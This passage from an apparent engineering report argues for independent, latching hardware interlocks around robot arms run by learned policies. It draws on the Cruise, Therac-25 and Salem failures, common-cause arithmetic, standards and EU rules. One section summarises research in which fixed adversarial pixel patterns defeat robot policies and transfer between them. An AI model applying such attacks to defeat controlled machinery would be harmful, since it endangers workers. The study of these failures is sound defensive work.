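A latch helps only if something changes before the reset. The worker can take the shiny casting out of the bin, cover a window or load that batch by hand. Restarting the computer is unlikely to help, because the network will still have the same weights. Removing the casting ends this episode but doesn't repair the network, and the next shiny casting may start another, so somebody also has to record the trips and report them to people who can retrain or replace the policy.

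### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her. Cruise (2024) filed reports from two investigations with California's utilities regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes.

At about 9:29 p.m., a human-driven Nissan hit the pedestrian at 21.7 mph and threw her into the taxi's lane. The taxi sent its first braking command a quarter of a second before it reached her, and it hit her at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her about a quarter of a second later. The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

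*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) puts that stop at about a twentieth of a second. The taxi then drove forward about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, dragging her along the road. As her body resisted the motion, one rear wheel began turning out of step with the others. This discrepancy put the taxi into a degraded state in which it slowed, stopping 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without the discrepancy, it could have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

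The taxi's software had detected a collision, but the lidar detected little of the pedestrian just before the impact, and the software placed her at the side of the vehicle instead of in front. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the response to a side impact was to pull over into the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but because of a map error, the software did not treat its position as a place to stop. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

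The decision to pull over seems to have come from a programmed collision procedure acting on a wrong estimate, so this isn't purely a case of a learned policy repeating a mistake. It is still a very good test of what a latch can do, because the taxi had stopped and nothing independent of the software's own assessment kept it from moving again.

Suppose an independent contact sensor on the bumper had cut the power to the drive motors and latched. The cutoff would not have depended on an accurate map or on identifying whether the pedestrian was in front or at the side. As long as the brakes held, the taxi would have stayed where it was after 1.78 seconds. The latch would have prevented the dragging, which Koopman says undoubtedly made her injuries much worse. It would not have prevented the Nissan or the taxi from hitting her, or the taxi's front wheel from running over her, because these happened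 before the taxi stopped.

Cruise's vehicles already had something close to a latch for malfunctions. In the more serious degraded states that Exponent lists, the vehicle parks with its hazard lights flashing, gets no new work, and is retrieved by a field team. A collision that the software classed as a side impact did not trigger this response.

The pedestrian's safety after a latch would also have depended on who could release it. Cruise's remote assistance staff worked in Arizona, perhaps 700 to 800 miles away. They connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have needed an override from them before it moved. A latch would have given them time to consider it. According to notes from an internal interview, one of them saw the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps". Yet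 Cruise's incident team first graded the crash as minor because remote assistance had described it as a "minor collision". Someone who described it that way might also have released the latch.

The rule about seeing the danger zone would have helped here. On a road, the zone includes the space under the vehicle, and Koopman says the vehicle should not move until the position of everyone nearby, including anyone who might be under it, is unambiguous. One of the taxi's side cameras showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, so a remote operator with that view and enough time might have noticed them. Emergency responders, who arrived about eight minutes after the impact, asked for the taxi to stay where it was.

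One reasonable objection is that a latch that acted on every light bump would block more streets. Cruise had already faced heavy criticism for vehicles that stopped and blocked traffic, and Koopman can imagine that this might have led its designers to favour pulling over. He still thinks a brief wait for remote assistance is justified after a collision. This seems right, since the company could have limited the delays by employing more remote assistance staff.

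The latch would also have kept only one vehicle from restarting. Cruise kept the rest of its fleet running after the crash, although other vehicles could have made the same error in the same situation. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and in November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. The recall statement, reproduced by the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International, concerned cases in which a vehicle might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary". Cruise says in its account of the findings that it updated the software to address the underlying issues.

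### The person who presses the button

A manual reset makes a person part of the interlock. HSE's typical figure of one error in ten demands covers operators' actions in general, so it is only a rough guide to how often people will make errors when resetting the interlock.

Suppose the person resets the relay without removing the cause one time in ten, independently at each reset. The demand then recurs with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the chance of a miss per episode is about 0.011. This is barely worse than with a perfect operator, so a moderately careful person is enough to get most of the latch's benefit.

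However, people's errors tend to repeat too. Someone who thinks the speed sensor is faulty will probably still think so after the next trip. If one person in ten never finds the cause and keeps resetting, while the other nine always find it, the chance of a miss averages about 0.018. If everyone resets immediately without looking, the chance goes back up to 0.09, and the latch only delays each restart. Operators of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine could resume treatment after some errors by pressing a single "proceed" key.

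Nuisance trips encourage workers to reset without looking. Suppose the arm trips fifty times a month, and dust drifting through the beams causes forty-nine of those trips. A worker who resets without looking is right forty-nine times, loses less production than a careful colleague, and has months of experience suggesting that trips mean nothing. Because the false trips reinforce the habit, it would be a little unfair to blame the worker alone for resetting the same way after the fiftieth.

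A learned controller can itself cause nuisance trips, for instance if it usually runs the arm just below the speed limit and sometimes drifts over. These overspeed trips may all look alike to the person resetting the arm, even if one happened because the network misread the scene. Better information would help that person tell them apart. HSE asks protection systems to indicate that a demand has occurred and that the necessary actions have taken place, and its guidance on alarms includes showing which alarm came first. For the arm, the display could also replay the last few seconds of camera images and speed measurements.

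HSE also asks plant operators to monitor repeat and nuisance alarms and how quickly people respond to them. A factory could monitor resets the same way. If workers typically press the button two seconds after the arm stops, they aren't diagnosing the cause. The factory could then let the worker at the cell reset the system after a first trip, but require a supervisor's key if a second trip with the same cause follows within an hour. This adds little work after isolated trips and makes someone look at repeated ones.

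When the interlock interrupts work too often, people also start to defeat it. They tape down a switch, hold a spare magnet against a door sensor or run a wire around a contact. This can raise the PFD much more than any component failure does. If the relay's PFD is 0.001 but someone has bypassed the curtain for 2% of the time that the arm runs, the chance that the interlock fails to act on a demand is about 0.021, assuming that demands are no more common during the bypass. They may well be more common, since people often bypass a curtain to reach inside.

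The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 adds a clause on minimising the motivation to defeat safety functions. DGUV explains that designers must consider whether a safety function is practical to work with when they first define it. For the reset, this could mean putting the button where the worker already walks and making the cell easy to clear. If a reset takes five minutes each time a speck of dust trips the interlock, workers will probably find a way to bypass it, so a stricter reset is not always safer.

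### Resetting from a distance

If the factory's operator resets the arms from an office to save time, the operator can no longer see the cells directly. By DGUV's account, the 2023 edition requires designers by default to limit remote access so that no dangerous situation can arise when people are in the hazard zone unnoticed. A remote reset could still be acceptable if a worker at the cell has to confirm that it is empty. HSE warns that remote diagnostic systems could start unexpected operations or change safety settings, and asks for communication between the remote specialist and people at the plant.

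A mass reset is more worrying because it makes one decision a common cause of failure across the whole fleet. In the earlier example, a thousand arms in different factories stopped on the same morning because their shared network misread castings in shiny wrapping. If a thousand workers each decide separately whether to restart an arm, and each is wrong with probability 0.1, about a hundred arms restart with the cause still in place. If one person with the same error rate decides for all of them, the expected number is still a hundred, but there is a one-in-ten chance that all thousand restart wrongly.

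Separate workers don't fully avoid this problem, because they may all phone the same help desk and follow the same bad advice. Restarting in stages works better. The operator can restart one arm in an empty cell, with the same kind of casting in the bin, and watch it. If it trips again, the other 999 stay stopped, and the factory has learned from a test that placed only one more demand on one interlock. If it doesn't trip, the operator can restart ten more. This is slower than restarting every arm with one button, but a fault shared by all of them is likely to show up before many are running.

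### When automatic reset is safer

These rules all allow exceptions to manual reset. Under ISO 13849-1, the need for manual confirmation depends on the risk assessment. IEC 61511 allows automatic reset if the safety requirements specification provides for it, and HSE allows a self-resetting trip if the designer can justify it. The best justification is that manual reset would be more dangerous than automatic reset.

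Suppose a pump at an unstaffed site trips when lightning disturbs its supply, and an engineer has to drive there at night and climb a ladder to reset it. The disturbance has usually passed within a second, so ρ might be 0.1. With p = 0.01, an automatic reset raises the chance of a miss per episode from 0.010 to about 0.011. If the drive and climb carry more than about a one-in-a-thousand chance of an equally serious injury, the automatic reset is safer. The case for automatic reset is stronger if the pump drains a tunnel or cools something, because every hour of waiting adds another hazard.

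Now suppose a learned policy runs the pump and causes the trips, with ρ at 0.9. Automatic reset raises the chance of a miss from 0.01 to 0.09, so the visit would need about an 8% chance of serious injury to be the worse option. Very few site visits are that dangerous, which usually makes the case for automatic reset much weaker when the controller caused the demand.

This suggests choosing the type of reset separately for each sensor. If a light curtain guards an opening too small for anyone to get completely inside, the beams show whether anyone is still in danger, and the arm can reasonably resume when the hand comes out. The network was not at fault, and if every reach required a manual reset, people would mostly learn to press the button without thinking. The overspeed trip on the same arm should latch, because a normal speed reading after the arm has stopped doesn't indicate what the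 network will do next. The relay only needs to register which sensor caused the trip, not work out why it happened.

Where a full latch is impractical, the designer can allow a limited number of automatic resets. With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.9, two automatic resets followed by a latch give at most three demands and a chance of a miss of about 0.027, compared with 0.09 for unlimited resets. The reset counter has to be in the interlock, not in the controller's software. It should return to zero only after a long period of normal running, because otherwise a policy that errs once every few minutes would never reach the limit. Designers of machines that switch to a fallback controller must likewise decide whether control may return to the learned policy automatically.

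## Separating the interlock from the control chain

If the controller's software kept the reset counter, one bug could drive the arm too fast and then set the count back to zero. Anything else the controller and the interlock share creates a similar risk, because a fault in the shared part can both cause a demand on the interlock and keep it from acting.

HSE asks plant designers to define how they will keep a protective system independent wherever it shares components, power, wiring routes, maintenance procedures or personnel with another system. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), an industry group's guidance for plant operators, applies the idea to sensors, logic, wiring and final elements. With a learned controller, the hazard analysis should be independent too.

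### What a shared part can do

Suppose the relay takes the arm's speed from the same joint encoder that the network uses. The encoder slips on its shaft and reports half the true speed. The network, trained to move the arm at 1.5 m/s, now drives it at 3 m/s, but the relay doesn't trip because its reading is still 1.5 m/s. This is worse than losing the relay's sensor at a random moment, because the same fault causes the overspeed and hides it from the relay. A separate encoder for the relay solves the problem, although two encoders of the same model may slip for the same reason. An engineer can guard against that by choosing a sensor that works on a different principle.

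Running the overspeed check as a program on the network's computer would save the cost of a relay, but the check would freeze whenever the computer did, even if the last command was full speed. The network could also delay the check without a crash, for instance when a cluttered image takes longer to process. Some plant controllers run control and safety programs in one unit, with internal barriers between them. According to the 61508 Association, there were few of these in 2017, and demonstrating independence is harder when both programs run on the same controller.

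A trip that shares an actuator with the controller can fail even if its sensors and logic work perfectly. If the valve that regulates a reactor's feed sticks open and the pressure rises, a trip that relies on closing the same valve can't lower it, so the plant needs a second valve on the pipe. On the arm, the pair of contactors serves the same purpose, cutting the power supply whatever state the drives are in.

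A blackout only stops the arm, but a voltage surge could corrupt the computer's output and damage the relay at the same time. If a trip has to start a cooling pump, even a blackout can disable both the controller and the protection. HSE therefore counts every utility a protective system depends on as part of that system.

Communication failures can be harder to notice. If the light curtain sends its signal over the same network as the camera images, a burst of images may delay the message that somebody has broken a beam. Safety protocols therefore treat the network as unreliable, an approach engineers call a black channel. The relay stops the arm unless a valid message arrives every few milliseconds, so most network faults cause only unnecessary stops. Separate cables avoid the delay, but if they run through the same tray, a fire could melt them together and hold the relay's signal on.

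Engineers will probably retrain the policy far more often than they change the relay's speed limit. If a technician loads both from the same laptop, a wrong file can raise the limit during a routine policy update. Passwords help, and so does a key switch on the relay that blocks changes. The policy's software should have no way to write to the relay. Attackers have compromised networked safety controllers before, so a safety certificate doesn't justify leaving one reachable from the control network.

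Maintenance can introduce the same fault into parts that have no physical connection. A technician who misreads a calibration procedure may make the same mistake on the network's speed sensor and then on the relay's. The 61508 Association recommends separate procedures and teams. A small factory may not be able to afford a second team, but it can ask a different person to test the relay afterwards by running the arm over the speed limit in an empty cell.

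The hazard analysis is probably the hardest part to separate. If nobody considers that the arm might throw a casting, training won't penalize the policy for throwing one, and nobody will build a barrier against it. A shared simulator can also introduce the same error into both the policy and the interlock. If it overstates how quickly the brakes act, the policy learns to move too fast near people, and an engineer who takes the stopping time from the same simulator puts the light curtain too close to the arm. Measuring the stopping time on the real arm keeps the simulator's error out of the light curtain's placement. A second group could list the hazards without seeing the first list, though people from the same industry may well overlook the same ones.

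### The beta factor

Sharing is also a problem inside the interlock. The relay has two contactors in series, and the arm stops if either one opens. Suppose each contactor has a probability p = 0.01 of being stuck closed when it needs to open. (This is high for a contactor, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) If the contactors fail independently, the probability that both are stuck is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand.

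The beta-factor model allows for common-cause failures. It assumes that a fraction β of each contactor's failures come from causes that disable both contactors at once, and that the rest are independent. The probability that both are stuck is then approximately

PFD = ((1 − β)p)² + βp

With β = 0.05, the independent part is about 0.00009 and the shared part is 0.0005, for a total of 0.00059. So if one failure in twenty has a shared cause, the pair is almost six times as likely to fail as it would be if all failures were independent.

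| β | PFD with two contactors | PFD with three contactors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00010 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.00020 | 0.00010 |
| 0.05 | 0.00059 | 0.00050 |
| 0.10 | 0.00108 | 0.00100 |

If the failures are independent, a third contactor cuts the PFD a hundredfold. With β at 0.05, it cuts the PFD by only about 15%, because adding contactors doesn't change the βp term. Reducing β, for example by using contactors from two makers or mounting them in separate cabinets, is then more useful than adding contactors.

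The model's weak point is the value of β. Common-cause failures are usually too rare for one factory to measure their rate, so engineers tend to choose β by scoring the design against a checklist of measures such as separation and diversity. The score leaves out any shared cause nobody has thought of. The simple version of the model also assumes that a shared cause always disables every contactor, which is a little pessimistic when there are three or more contactors.

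A neural network and a relay are too different for a standard β to describe what they share, but a similar calculation applies. In the earlier case, one demand a year and a PFD of 0.001 meant harm about once in a thousand years. If 2% of the demands come from something that also disables the relay, such as the slipping encoder, the rate of harm becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.021 a year, which is once in 48 years. Halving the relay's PFD would barely change this rate.

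### The Therac-20 and the Therac-25

The history of two radiotherapy machines provides some of the best evidence on separating interlocks from the control chain. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed that history in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, using lawsuits, correspondence and government records.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and the French company CGR built the Therac-20 by adding a computer to an older machine that could work without one. They kept the older machine's hardware protection, including independent circuits that monitored electron-beam scanning. AECL then designed the Therac-25 around computer control. AECL reused software from the earlier machines but decided not to duplicate all of their hardware interlocks, and relied more on software for safety.

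Both machines had the same software error. After an operator typed in the beam type and energy, the software spent about eight seconds setting the magnets. If the operator corrected an entry during that time, one part of the software could pick up the correction while another missed it. On the Therac-25, the turntable could then be in the electron position while other beam settings were still those for X-rays. The software seems not to have checked for this mismatch.

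On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. When she turned the beam on, the machine shut down with the message "Malfunction 54". It displayed a treatment pause, which indicated a low-priority problem. The displayed dose was only 6 of the 202 units she had requested. The machine's frequent pauses had until then been only an inconvenience. She pressed "P" to proceed, and the machine delivered a second burst before shutting down again.

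The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when she pressed the key. She couldn't see or hear him because neither the video nor the audio monitor was working that day. Later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. He died five months after the accident.

Engineers from AECL spent a day testing the machine, failed to reproduce the message and suggested an electrical fault. The centre put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died of the overdose on 1 May. After this overdose, Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked with the operator until they could produce the message at will. The error appeared only when they edited the prescription quickly, as an experienced operator would.

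The Therac-25 had an interlock that shut off the beam, but it took 0.3 seconds, which was too slow. The software also controlled how fast the machine fired pulses during that time, and the rate varied widely from one machine to another, so the interlock did not put a fixed cap on the dose. The pause did not work as a latch either, since one key let the operator repeat the overdose before anyone had looked for the cause.

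Students at the University of Chicago learned radiotherapy on a Therac-20. When a new class started, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week, then ran normally for months. After the Tyler accidents, the centre's physicist, Frank Borger, found that certain editing sequences coincided with the blown fuses, and traced them to the bug behind those accidents. On the Therac-20, the bug was only a nuisance because the protective circuits had stopped the beam from turning on.

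This is strong evidence that a separate interlock can prevent harm from an error that nobody knows about. The circuits only had to detect an unsafe beam, not the bug. The error recurred whenever somebody typed in the same way, and the circuits repeatedly kept it from causing harm. A learned policy's errors also tend to recur in the same situation.

A few months of blown fuses at one centre are too little evidence to estimate the circuits' PFD. The comparison between the Therac-20 and the Therac-25 isn't a controlled experiment either, since the Therac-25 also had a new type of accelerator and a higher energy. The Therac-20's circuits happened to measure a quantity that this bug affected. A different bug might have delivered too large a dose with a correctly scanned beam, which a scanning monitor would not have caught. A learned controller could also make many other kinds of error.

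The blown fuses were a warning, but nobody traced their cause until patients had died on a different machine. An interlock that works well can make the controller look safer than it is. A factory that removed its relay because the policy had never hurt anyone would make much the same mistake as AECL.

AECL's March 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 missed a chance to reveal the danger earlier because, as Leveson and Turner explain, it assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and left any remaining ones out of its fault tree. The analysis put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the figure. Operators could also change the interlock limits through a calibration program in the machine's software, so the limits were not fully separate from the controller.

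After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, AECL modified its Therac-25 machines and claimed that the hazard rate had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, later developed striped burns, the hospital did not believe the machine could be responsible, partly because of this claim. AECL recalled the Therac-25 in 1987 for design changes that included hardware safeguards against software errors.

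### Salem

Hardware can share faults too, as failures at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey showed in February 1983. In this type of reactor, electric power holds the control rods above the core, and two breakers in series can cut that power. If either breaker opens, the rods drop and the chain reaction stops. At Salem, the protection system correctly sent the trip signal, but neither breaker opened, and the operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. Both breakers had failed the same way a few days earlier, but nobody noticed because an operator had tripped the reactor manually at almost the same moment.

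Both breakers relied on the same kind of small mechanism, which was meant to release the breaker when the trip signal cut off the mechanism's current. Poor maintenance, including inadequate lubrication, had left these mechanisms prone to sticking. The manual trip worked because it also energised a second coil in each breaker, which released the breaker in a different way. US regulators later required plants with similar breakers to connect the automatic signal to this coil as well.

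The control system did not cause these failures, and stricter separation from it would not have prevented them. A third breaker with the same design and maintenance might well have stuck too. The beta-factor model represents such shared failures with the βp term, which extra copies do not reduce. The second coil helped because it did not depend on the mechanism that had stuck.

For the robot arm, Therac is a reason to keep the relay away from the network's computer, and Salem is a reason not to give the relay two identical contactors that the same technician services on the same day. HSE suggests diversity of technology, construction, manufacturer or software when several electronic protective systems guard against the same hazard. With diverse parts, the factory has to stock different spares and train people to maintain both designs. That is probably worth doing for two contactors from different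 makers, but it may not be for two complete relays of different designs.

### Separation in process and nuclear plants

IEC 61511, the standard for safety systems in process plants, requires designers to address the separation of control from protection. The 61508 Association's reasons for keeping them apart include reducing common-cause and systematic failures, limiting access to the safety system, and letting engineers change the control system without disturbing the protection. The last reason matters most for a factory that retrains its policy every week, but it holds only if the relay's calculations are based on the fastest motion the drives can produce.

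The Association describes four common arrangements:

| Arrangement | What control and protection share |
|---|---|
| Air-gapped | No networks, workstations, logic units, or inputs and outputs |
| Interfaced | A data link between the two logic units, typically a simple serial connection |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes the engineers' workstation |
| Common | The logic unit itself, and sometimes the rack that holds the input and output modules |

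The Association calls the air gap a legacy concept and says integrated systems are increasingly prevalent. Independent certifiers approve all four arrangements, but the Association warns that cyber security risks grow with integration, and that the same people may engineer and maintain both the interlock and the control system when the systems are integrated or common. A factory that lets a learning system update itself over the plant network has good reason to choose an arrangement from the first two rows of the table.

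Nuclear rules also require separation, but they allow some shared parts. In the United States, a control system may use a component of the protection system, such as a sensor, only if enough protection remains when that component fails or is out of service. A designer could apply the same test to the robot cell by assuming that each shared part in turn has failed in the worst way and checking whether the remaining equipment would still stop the arm.

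### Standards for AI-controlled equipment

Few safety standards deal with learned controllers directly. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. The robot arm with its conventional relay falls within the report's scope, but because it is a technical report, it offers guidance rather than requirements that a manufacturer could certify against.

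TR 5469 gives an example scheme that classifies AI by its effect on safety. Level A covers AI that is part of the safety system in operation, and Level B covers AI that engineers use only to develop that system. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, for instance by raising or lowering the demand rate. Level D covers AI that has no effect on the safety function because of "sufficient segregation and behaviour control".

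Level C seems a better fit for the arm's network than Level D, even when the relay is completely separate, because the network still affects how often the relay has to act. The scheme therefore accounts for a dependence that a wiring diagram would not show.

ISO and IEC are also developing a technical specification, TS 22440, which will include requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, lists the use of non-AI safety functions to protect a system that uses AI as one of the part's subjects. BSI, the British standards body, says specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together. The specification was still in draft in spring 2026, so manufacturers could not yet rely on it as a finished document. ISO/IEC closed comments on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains worked examples, on 11 April, and a draft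 at that stage normally needs further approval before publication.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law will treat learned safety devices differently from conventional ones from 20 January 2027, when Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, replaces the existing Machinery Directive. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of machinery that need third-party assessment. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and another is machinery with such systems built in.

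The arm's network would probably not fall into either category, because it moves castings and the relay performs the safety function. The relay wouldn't either, because it doesn't learn. But if the factory replaced the light curtain with a neural network that detects people, the cell could well need the third-party assessment. This gives manufacturers a practical reason to keep safety functions in conventional hardware.

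A learned controller without a safety function may still have to meet other requirements. *UK Machinery Legislation*, an overview by the law firm Gowling WLG (2026), explains that machinery with self-evolving behaviour must stay within defined limits however its behaviour changes in operation. Manufacturers must also protect signals, software and data against accidental or intentional corruption. An external interlock with fixed limits looks like one of the simplest ways to meet the first requirement, as long as the limits cover the relevant hazards.

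It is less clear which policies count as self-evolving. The consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the regulation does not define the term. A policy that keeps learning on the factory floor seems to qualify. A policy trained in advance and then frozen does not change in operation, although its behaviour still comes from training. Its errors can repeat across a fleet just as easily, so the distinction matters less for the interlock's design than it may for the manufacturer's paperwork.

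Rules for some older kinds of machinery already suit a learned controller quite well. The consolidated text of the European Union regulation (2026) requires hoists that carry people between fixed landings to have devices against uncontrolled movement that can stop the carrier at its maximum load and highest foreseeable speed. A designer can follow this rule without knowing how the controller usually drives the hoist.

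The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026. Previously, a machine with a high-risk AI safety component could have fallen under both the Machinery Regulation and the detailed requirements of the EU's AI Act. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amendment moves those requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add them through further legislation that applies by 2 August 2028.

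The Omnibus also clarifies what "safety function" means in the AI Act. An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, but not if the provider intends it solely for automation or better performance. On this reading, the arm's network has no safety function, which is reasonable if a relay protects the workers. But the definition depends on the provider's intention. In a cell without a relay, the same network might be all that keeps the arm away from people, even if its provider sold it purely for automation.

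An opinion piece from Social Europe argues that the delay until 2028 leaves AI safety components in machinery without equivalent binding rules. Its example is a forklift whose AI-based emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, emphasises in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the regulation's essential health and safety requirements still apply in full. Until specific standards exist, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act. The criticism has some force for the forklift, where the learned system is itself the protection. It applies much less to the robot arm, whose relay contains no AI and must meet the ordinary machinery requirements either way.

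## How errors in learned controllers are correlated

Instead of buying a relay, a factory could train a second neural network to watch the first, or run three policies and let them vote. Both plans depend on the networks making different mistakes. Long before robots ran on learned policies, software engineers hoped for the same thing from N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. If each version gets one input in a thousand wrong and the versions fail independently, any given pair will both be wrong on only one input in a million.

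### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson tested this in 1984, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to read simulated radar reflections, check fifteen geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each of the 27 programs first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on another million tests and compared its outputs with those of a reference program.

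The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. One program from the University of Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from the University of California at Irvine failed 936 times. They shared 325 of those failures, compared with about two expected by chance.

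Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. When asked which parts were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes the theory that explains this. Some inputs are harder than others for every version, so if one version fails, the input is probably a hard one and the other version is more likely to fail too. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that two versions each get a tenth of the hard inputs wrong and all the easy ones right. Each version fails once in a thousand inputs, as before. Even if they fail independently on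 the hard inputs, they fail together once in ten thousand inputs, a hundred times as often as the simple calculation predicts.

The experiment covered one problem and fairly short programs, and Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to others. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of describing it inaccurately.

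Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. The study varied the agent, the language model behind it and the programming language, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Twenty-one programs failed at least once. Of the 210 pairs they form, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those 121 paired programs written by different agents. The most common mistake was to assume that the smallest circle containing three points always passes through all three.

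These programs are ordinary code, so the result doesn't directly measure how learned controllers fail, but it does suggest that switching suppliers does little to make the mistakes differ. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) adds that most research on such code has measured how correct or varied the programs are, which doesn't show whether they fail independently.

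### Over time

A trained network with fixed weights gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, build this into their definition of a classifier's error rate:

G = Σ 1{N(x) ≠ f(x)} × O(x)

The sum covers every possible input x. N(x) is the network's answer, f(x) is the right answer, and O(x) is the probability of meeting that input in use. The term 1{N(x) ≠ f(x)} equals 1 if the network is wrong and 0 if it is right, so all the randomness in G comes from which inputs turn up. Bensalem and colleagues point out that G is equivalent to the PFD in IEC 61508. For the robot arm, "wrong answer" would have to mean something like "dangerous movement", but the same reasoning applies as long as the policy doesn't choose its actions at random.

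Consecutive camera images look much alike, so errors can cluster. An error rate of one casting in a thousand could mean an occasional isolated mistake, or a month without any followed by an afternoon of them while the sun is low. G is the same in both cases, so an engineer could not learn which to expect from a test on shuffled images. In the second case, the relay would have to stop the arm repeatedly in one afternoon.

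In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence of how persistent such errors can be in robot policies. They attacked policies that imitate human demonstrations on simulated robot arms. For each policy, they computed one fixed pattern of small pixel changes, limited to about 6% of the brightness range, and added it to every camera image. On the easiest task, lifting a cube, the success rate of the simplest kind of policy fell from 97% to 7%. On a harder task, moving a drinks can between bins, a diffusion policy's success rate fell from 97% to zero. Each figure comes from 150 runs with varied starting positions, so the same disturbance made the diffusion policy fail almost wherever the can was.

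A scratch on a lens would also stay in the same place from one image to the next, but it would be accidental. When Kalra and colleagues added random noise within the same brightness limit, the diffusion policy still succeeded 99% of the time on the can task. This suggests most accidental disturbances are much less harmful than an attack of the same size.

Choosing actions partly at random doesn't reliably stop a policy from repeating its errors. Kalra and colleagues suspect that randomness explains why some policies resisted the attacks better on the cube task. But the fixed pattern still defeated a diffusion policy on the can task, even though such a policy starts from random noise and refines it into a movement. The researchers think the pattern pushed every step of the refinement in the same direction. This kind of randomness therefore can't replace a latch, since the policy may well make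 the same error again after a reset.

### Across machines

Copies of a weight file are identical, so if a thousand robot arms run the same network, every arm will make the same mistake when it receives the same input. Two contactors from the same batch, by contrast, wear differently, so they rarely fail in the same week.

However, controllers that share a weakness fail at the same time only if they meet the input that triggers it at the same time. Low sun reaches factories in different countries at different hours, so errors caused by glare would be spread across the day. A new kind of wrapping from a shared supplier could reach all the factories on the same morning, and a software update could change every arm overnight. The vehicles that Cruise recalled all shared a weakness, but only one of them dragged a pedestrian.

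A fleet's owner might try to make errors less correlated by training a separate network for each factory. Kalra and colleagues tested something close to this by computing a pattern on one policy and applying it to another trained separately with the same algorithm. On their hardest task, fitting a square nut over a rod, a pattern from one diffusion policy cut another's success rate to 12%, compared with 96% under random noise. On the can task, it cut the rate from 99% to zero. It made almost no difference on the cube task, where a policy can move a little inaccurately and still succeed.

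Separate training runs produced different weights but many of the same weaknesses. An owner who pays for a thousand training runs on similar data may therefore get much less diversity than they would expect from that many runs.

### Across versions and models

The next option is to use different kinds of models. Kalra and colleagues also applied each pattern to policies trained with other algorithms. The table gives success rates on the can task for four of the five algorithms they studied. (The fifth rarely managed the task even without an attack.)

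| Source of the pattern | Success of simple imitation | Success of recurrent network | Success of diffusion policy | Success of transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 72% | 83% | 99% | 93% |
| Simple imitation | 2% | 48% | 31% | 91% |
| Recurrent network | 24% | 48% | 61% | 83% |
| Diffusion policy | 1% | 11% | 0% | 50% |
| Transformer | 46% | 52% | 50% | 30% |

Every pattern did more damage than random noise to every kind of policy, though the effect of the simple policy's pattern on the transformer was too small to mean much. A pattern from the diffusion policy nearly always defeated the simple policy, but the diffusion policy still succeeded almost a third of the time against the simple policy's pattern. On the nut task, the simple policy's pattern barely affected the diffusion policy, which succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 96% under random noise. An engineer can't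 tell from two models' design differences how much their errors overlap, and has to measure it on the task in question.

All these policies used the same type of image-processing network, ResNet-18, which is one possible reason for the overlap. Kalra and colleagues leave open whether the overlap comes from shared visual features, similar architectures, similar training objectives or the task itself. The cause matters in practice because an engineer could address shared visual features by using a different image network, but no change to the model would remove overlap caused by the task.

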